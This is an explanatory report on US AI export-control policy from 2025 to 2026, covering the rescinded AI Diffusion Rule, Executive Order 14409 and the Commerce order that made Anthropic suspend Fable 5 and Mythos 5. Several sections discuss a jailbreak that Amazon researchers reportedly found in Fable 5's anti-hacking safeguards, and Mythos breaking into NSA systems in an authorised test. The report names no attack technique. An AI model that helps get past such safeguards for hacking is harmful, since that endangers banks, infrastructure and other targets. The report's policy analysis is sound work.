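On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced the "rescission" of the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

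Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted the United States to remain at the forefront of AI. BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, as the law firm Jenner & Block reported in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. These objections concerned the rule's burden on American companies and did not address BIS's earlier argument that foreign adversaries might steal or copy model weights.

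The administration still pursued some AI export controls. Along with the announcement, it issued guidance against using certain Huawei chips and planned to warn companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

### Whether the rule still exists

BIS would have to publish another rule to remove this one from the Code of Federal Regulations, because a press release cannot do so. Many accounts of the announcement nonetheless give the impression that BIS repealed the rule. Akin Gump wrote in its headline that BIS "rescinds" it, and AGORA labels it "now defunct".

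Commerce's wording was inconsistent. The web version of its press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version said it had "initiated" one. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the legal status of the announcement.

Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. GAO agreed in its May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the rule had not been formally rescinded. The rule was still legally in effect, but Commerce was acting as if it had already repealed it.

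GAO then considered whether the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress a special procedure for rejecting them. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed and concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, because Commerce had suspended the requirements for everyone rather than just setting priorities or deciding case by case.

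Commerce had not sent the policy to Congress, and BIS had not indicated whether it would, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO's decision therefore cast doubt on the non-enforcement policy but did not bring the weights control back into use, because GAO cannot order Commerce to enforce a regulation.

BIS had nearly replaced the AI Diffusion Rule earlier that year. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The new rule was part of the same rulemaking under a new name. It might not have removed the control on weights, because BIS had said in its 2025 regulatory plans that it intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the new rule on March 13, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws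 AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The online Code of Federal Regulations still contained *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, which covers model weights classified under 4E091, on August 27, 2026. This is strong evidence that the weights control had not been repealed by then, though it does not rule out a repeal in the autumn. Commerce therefore already had a regulation covering model weights when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but it had promised not to enforce that regulation, which placed no new restrictions on API access.

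## May 2025 to early June 2026: from deregulation to voluntary review of models

After abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Trump administration spent almost a year promoting American AI abroad and opposing rules on models at home. It began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. On June 2, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most powerful models to the government before releasing them. Participation was voluntary, and the order did not use export-control law.

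### Selling American AI abroad

When Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to work with "trusted foreign countries" on AI while keeping the technology from adversaries, Nextgov reported. That July, the White House set out a broader policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who was special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. They wrote that the decision to release a model openly or keep it closed was "fundamentally up to the developer".

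In the plan, the White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate national-security risks in frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the White House reasoned that American models were ahead, so their risks would preview what foreign adversaries would soon have. But Mondaq's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* described the plan's proposals for new export controls as covering chipmaking equipment, not models.

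Trump also wanted to help companies sell models to foreign buyers. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would offer these buyers a package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government would support the best packages, for example with loans and loan guarantees.

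The Department of Commerce (2026) invited proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026, so Lutnick was still asking companies to export AI models when he restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. "Export" had its everyday commercial meaning in this programme. Trump required proposals to comply with export controls but did not say whether those controls applied to API access.

Sriram Krishnan, a former technology executive and investor, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. He explained the programme by defining the AI race as a contest to get most of the world to use American chips, models and applications (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). By that definition, a Brazilian company that pays to use Claude helps the United States win. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, contrasted this with Biden's approach, which had relied heavily on restricting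 chips.

Sacks and Krishnan shaped policy from the White House, but the legal power over exports belonged to Lutnick and Kessler. Up to June 2026, they had not used it to limit who could use an American model.

### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to make its software available for "all lawful uses". That would have made the law the only limit on how the department used the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insisted on also restricting their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

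After weeks of bitter negotiations failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting the company. Trump then announced that all government agencies had to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Trump's ban was on hold by mid-April, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*.

The designation concerned the government's own suppliers. It was not an export control, and Anthropic could still sell to customers abroad. But the dispute left some Pentagon officials loathing the company and its chief executive just as Anthropic was about to announce a model that much of the government would want.

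### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. A criminal could use such a model to break into a bank, but the bank could use it to find and fix the same flaws first. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, such as large technology companies and banks.

*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks. On April 17 Bessent joined a meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the government's dealings with Anthropic.

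Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos. One official told Axios that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic. Another complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain-risk designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

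Anthropic could keep Mythos away from hackers, but it had no control over its competitors. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. This was probably the best argument for a government policy on such models, since one company's caution would not protect banks for long.

### Plans for government testing

Several parts of the government were already working on tests. In late April, the office of Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House as national cyber director, met with technology companies and trade groups. The office was considering having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. A person familiar with the plan said work on it had begun before Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

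In early May the New York Times reported that Trump might order a review of all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block them. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a new medicine. Economic and technology advisers worried that a review would delay useful products, while national security officials worried more about a major cyberattack.

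Meanwhile, on May 5, Commerce announced voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Influence moves to Bessent and Wiles

Sacks had stepped down on March 26. As a special government employee, he could work only 130 days in any 12 months, and he had reached that limit, Bose reported for Reuters. He became co-chair of a council of outside advisers on science and technology. Krishnan announced on June 6 that he would leave at the end of the month, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

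After Sacks left, Wiles and Bessent told associates they planned to take a more active role in AI policy, according to Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*. Wiles had rarely dealt with AI day to day, but she took Bessent's concerns about the financial system seriously. Bessent did not oversee AI testing. His influence seems to have come partly from his position at Treasury and partly from the trust that banks and other companies had in him.

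Cairncross, whose job was the more obvious fit for a cybersecurity problem, thought Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together.

Lutnick was the last to gain influence. Some insiders had considered him out of favour because he strayed from the administration's message in television interviews and lacked a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction. His standing recovered after he signed the June 12 letter to Anthropic. Within days he was leading talks about access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. Axios did not list Kessler among the people running AI policy, although his agency administers export controls.

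### The cancelled signing

By May 20, the White House had an executive order ready and had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next day. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

Sacks, by then outside the White House, had called Trump. He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that a review could slow them down and help China. He also warned that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also mentions reports that the White House cancelled because some chief executives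 had planned to send deputies.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted a stronger order. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to require tests of advanced models. Work on testing continued without a signed order, and CAISI was reportedly forming a task force with other agencies to conduct classified evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*.

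In a piece published on May 26, less than three weeks before the June 12 letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a review would have drawbacks. A company that took part might release its model later than a competitor that did not, and CAISI might lack the staff to test every model in time. They still favoured the order, arguing that without an agreed procedure, officials would keep seeking access to models through private deals, and that in an emergency the White House would improvise and probably overreach.

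### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on June 2. Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, concerns the government's own computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start improving their defences and told Treasury to form a "clearinghouse" where government and industry could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

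In Section 3, which deals with frontier models, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to design a review process. The Department of War would act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks. The departments had to consult Cairncross, Kratsios and Lutnick, among others.

They would first create a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks. They would then choose a threshold, and a model that reached it would be a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify. The order does not define the term further, and it does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

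A developer could count training operations to estimate whether the AI Diffusion Rule would cover its model, but under the 2026 order it would have to ask the government. Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to find dangerous models than counting operations. But because the process is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats companies equally, and a developer may not know whether its model is covered until late in development.

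A developer with a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". If a company planned to give a model to several banks on September 1, it could give the government access from August 2. The order sets no date for releasing the model to everyone else. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Bond and Shivaram, 2026), like many other news reports, described this as a review before public release, which differs from the order's text.

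The government and the developer would choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Trump did not say what makes an organisation trustworthy or how long its early access could last. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) warned that the government and a developer could restrict a model to these partners indefinitely. This would require the developer's agreement, though some developers might like having official approval and a privileged set of customers.

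### The promise not to require licences

Trump stated in section 3(c) that nothing in the section lets officials impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on companies that want to build new AI models or make them available to others.

The clause stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence requirement, but not from using another law. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the clause "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. In section 5 Trump also left intact any authority that the law gives to a department, including Commerce's power under ECRA to require export licences. He specified that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue the government simply for breaking the promise in section 3(c).

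The clause may have added little. Trump cited no particular statute for the order, whereas Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models. The *Chokepoint State* essay in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a licensing system with no basis in statute. The promise would have meant more if it had covered the laws under which the government could already require licences.

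### What changed from the May draft

The signed order was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The main change was that Trump cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14.

Trump also gave Lutnick a formal role, though only a right to be consulted. The draft had required the three departments to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of Commerce that includes CAISI. The final text required them to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director. Neither version mentioned BIS.

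Section 3(c), which promises not to require licences, has the same wording in the final order as in the draft that Gizmodo published, although the *Right Map* essay in Just Security described it as an addition. Trump had therefore turned down an order containing this promise in May, then accepted it in June with a shorter review.

Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this a minor win for the industry in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because the government would still set the standards and help choose who got early access. The fear that the system would become mandatory also remained.

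### Reactions to the order

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as cooperation with industry and contrasted it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". In a social media post, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said such oversight would harm free speech and innovation.

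Democrats welcomed the change but wanted more. Senator Mark Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Senator Bernie Sanders said that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans and that Congress had to act, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

The *Right Map* essay in Just Security argued in more detail for a binding rule, because a voluntary review cannot reach a reckless developer, or one that cooperates today and changes its mind next year. In cybersecurity, testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has found and exploited a flaw, so the planned benchmark could support a mandatory review. For cyber risks, this is a good reply to the usual objection that nobody can measure the dangers of AI well enough to base a legal requirement on them.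 It doesn't help with dangers that are harder to test.

Others thought the order gave the wrong people too much power. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, would decide which models were covered. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but was worried about the NSA director's discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Ten days after the signing, the government restricted Anthropic's models, but it used the Commerce Department and export-control law, not the NSA or the new order.

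## June 11 and 12, 2026: how the order to Anthropic was decided

The government took about a day to decide on the order. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, and by 10 p.m. the company had switched off Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how the company responded when officials raised it.

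### The earlier dispute over Mythos

Some officials had wanted export controls before Amazon found anything. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 American software companies. It next gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list. But Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report described in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

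One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls at the time, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the customer without any such threat.

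The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out. But a source close to Anthropic confirmed part of the story to Herrera and Nolan, saying the government had asked the company to cut off a telecommunications firm.

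### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It is built on Mythos 5 but has safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Only a limited group received Mythos 5 itself. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

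Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved the release. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days earlier. If so, it is hard to call the release itself reckless.

Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on June 2. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had told the company that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. But departments had until August 1 to design the order's review process, and it did not exist yet, so Anthropic could at most have broken an informal understanding.

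Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the release and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Jassy had a previously scheduled call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned the finding, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

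Some reports, including The Irish Times', put Jassy's talks with officials on Friday. Thursday seems more likely, since Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also puts them on Thursday, and officials were already calling Anthropic early on Friday afternoon. He may have spoken to them on both days.

It is also unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked for feedback (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem, but it also competes with Anthropic.

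### Friday's calls

The White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in this first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several tense calls with Bessent, Lutnick, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others, according to a Politico account summarised by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. The officials thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security risk, and Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

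The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was available. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said it had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says it had 90 minutes, received little detail and never refused to fix anything.

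These accounts may be compatible. If the White House first called at 1 p.m., the 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Officials could therefore have set that deadline and also spent hours trying to persuade the company.

Both sides may also be right about the alleged refusal. The Irish Times reported that, according to security experts, fixing this kind of problem would take weeks of research and might not prevent new jailbreaks. Anthropic could have agreed on Friday afternoon to work on a fix, but it could not have finished one that day. In practice, officials were asking it to withdraw the model, and it did not do so until Lutnick ordered it to get a licence.

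Anthropic's complaint about the lack of warning is only partly convincing. Amazon had told the company about the jailbreak before the White House called. But according to a source familiar with Anthropic, the company had no sign that the government considered the export of Fable 5 a threat to national security.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether they had requested a voluntary pause. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the decision and a chance to fix the problem.

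### Trump's role

Lutnick signed the letter, but Trump personally authorised the restriction and put Lutnick in charge of the dispute, according to Quartz, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’* (Holland, 2026) also describes the order as Trump's.

The following week, Axios (2026) asked Trump whether he considered Anthropic or its chief executive a threat to national security. He said he no longer did, but that "a week ago, maybe" he had. He added that "a competitor and a part owner", meaning Amazon, had "turned Anthropic in".

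Trump did not say in these remarks that he had approved the order, so the evidence that he approved it comes from journalists and their sources. His approval is quite plausible, because Lutnick would have taken a considerable political risk by acting alone against a company that investors had recently valued at $965 billion.

Trump praised Amodei for responding "very responsibly", while one of his officials accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Trump may have meant how quickly the company obeyed the letter, since he also mentioned that people could go to prison.

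### What the letter required

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. Anthropic would need permission for particular transactions and could not rely on a standing exception. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person, wherever they were, and applied "until further notice", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

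He explicitly included deemed exports, so Anthropic could not let an Indian engineer on a work visa use Fable 5 in San Francisco without a licence. He also included deemed reexports, which are releases in one foreign country to a citizen of another, such as an Indian engineer in London. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown noted, so the company would have needed licences for some of its researchers.

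Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be right if Lutnick named the risk without giving evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's statement that he provided no specific details.

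The order was much broader than this reason suggests, since it applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy agency. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence. But a ban limited to China would have changed little formally, because Anthropic already prohibited access from there. A worldwide rule could also cover Chinese users with accounts in other countries.

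### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans in the United States from using the models, but Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, Herrera and Nolan reported. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but this would not have identified foreigners in the United States, such as a German student in Boston, whose access the order also covered.

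Asking users for their passports would not have fully solved the problem either, because some people with foreign passports have green cards and so do not count as foreign persons. A business customer might also have staff of many nationalities using one account. Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so even a small error rate could have meant many violations.

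Anthropic therefore cut off all its customers from the affected models but kept its other models running. With more time, it might have built a service for verified Americans. The government may have kept its access, since The Irish Times reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

Several officials had wanted something close to this outcome, though the White House said it had never wanted it to happen. Sacks said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. Another official said the government had tried to get the company to pause the release and that the model had to remain locked down, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). By restricting only foreigners, the government got the withdrawal it had asked for on Friday afternoon.

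### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic distinguishes between universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. In its statement, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It said the jailbreak it was shown had revealed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

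Officials thought the problem was much broader. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Nolan reported that an official told Axios other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none was more capable than Mythos.

Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 was irrelevant if the officials were right, because users could then have gone on to do far more harmful things than Amazon had demonstrated. If Anthropic was right, users gained nothing they could not get elsewhere.

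The public evidence favours Anthropic. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought other models could do similar things and the government had overreacted (Sy and Hudgins). He added that the administration had released little information about what had alarmed it. The administration may have had classified evidence that outsiders could not assess.

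Anthropic had made its position harder to defend by warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Sacks said that Anthropic, which had always called for safety to come first, had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

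The company replied that it had never promised perfect safeguards. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. One official still faulted Anthropic for releasing the model when it knew a jailbreak was possible.

Anthropic warned that judging every company this way would stop the release of all new frontier models. That is probably an exaggeration, because officials were worried only about models at least as capable as Mythos. But the warning is reasonable for those models, since nobody knows how to build safeguards that cannot be bypassed. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

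### Other possible motives

A person familiar with the matter said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. Gizmodo took the suspicion to be about the South Korean company, which had already lost its access.

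The official who wanted the model locked down gave Axios another reason: the government first needed to strengthen its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This would have justified a delay even if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak at once, but Sacks suggested that a fix would be enough for Fable 5 to return.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI caused the order, though it may have made officials less patient. The administration denied that it was punishing the company for the dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut this denial by writing on X that every passing day proved his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Hegseth was not among the officials named as taking part in Friday's calls. Bessent was, and he had helped repair relations with Anthropic in April.

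### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order in July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing, S&P Global reported. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and "wasn't based on a phone call".

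When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He added that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models.

Kessler's answer does not contradict the reports about Amazon, because Jassy's warning could have prompted an evaluation. But officials called Anthropic the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left CAISI very little time for new tests. Kessler may have meant the tests done before the launch, but agencies in his own department had reportedly approved Fable 5 based on those tests. Or he may have meant a judgement about who might obtain the models, which had worried officials since the dispute over the South Korean company.

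On June 11 the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test, according to an Economist report relayed by TechSpot. This supports Kessler's claim that the government had its own evidence of the danger. But Rudd was describing what Mythos could do, and his account does not establish that the NSA had verified Amazon's finding about Fable 5's safeguards.

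Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which is not required for is-informed letters. But Bessent and Cairncross took part in Friday's calls, even though Treasury and the cyber director's office do not usually review export licences. Kessler was not among the officials named in accounts of the calls.

Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. But when Keith Self, a Republican, asked about scrutinising the agency's policies before funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

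Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward if it did not want to. Kessler pointed to the officially voluntary review described in Executive Order 14409. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it, which was a warning that BIS might restrict their exports.

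## The powers the order cited and the powers it could have used

Lutnick relied on two legal powers in the June 12 letter, according to Mayer Brown. A section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies. A BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets the agency require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The government can use either power by private letter, but neither fits an order covering every foreign person. Both apply only to exports, so Commerce would also have to show that giving someone access to a model is an export.

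### Interim controls on emerging technologies

Congress wrote section 4817 in 2018 because it worried American companies might give foreigners important technology that the government did not yet control. An earlier proposal would have had the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States also review some American investments abroad. Congress chose export controls instead, with a process that involves several agencies and the public, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*.

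The government must first identify a technology as emerging or foundational. Under section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president leads this work with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They look for technologies that are essential to national security and that certain other controls do not already cover. They must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. They must also give the public a chance to comment.

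Commerce then controls the "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the part of the law that sets out this process. It can publish a regulation or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore clearly allowed Commerce to send is-informed letters for emerging technologies before writing a regulation, but apparently only after the government has identified the technology.

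There is no public sign that the government had identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or models like them. In 2018 BIS listed AI as a possible emerging technology, but only to ask for help deciding what to control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place* describes a congressional commission's report that criticised Commerce for asking for comments twice and then taking no further action.

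Commerce's best argument on identification is probably that it had already done the necessary work for the AI Diffusion Rule, when four departments studied model weights for a year and the public sent in comments. But BIS had studied the export of weights and decided not to restrict API access, and the administration had since disowned the rule.

The government could also argue that interim controls are of little use in an emergency if officials must wait for public comments first. BIS avoided section 4817 for its 2022 chip controls because the comment period would have delayed them. An interim control can still cover the months between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation.

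In their June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public process. They cited section 4817(b)(2)(B), but the process is in subsection (a). Subsection (b)(2) concerns how strict a control should be. Commerce may set the level of control in coordination with Defense, State and other agencies, and must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. At a minimum, it must normally require licences for countries under a US embargo. Congress evidently expected controls to vary by country, but Lutnick treated Britain and Russia alike.

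Kessler's defence was that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review. That may be right for a letter under section 744.22, but section 4817 requires several departments to take part in identifying the technology before Commerce can send a letter. No court had settled how these two steps fit together. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that Commerce had never used this power before.

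### Military-intelligence users

*Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (BIS, 2021) introduced the controls on military intelligence. They apply to anything subject to the EAR, including items not on the control list, so Lutnick could use the controls without identifying an emerging technology.

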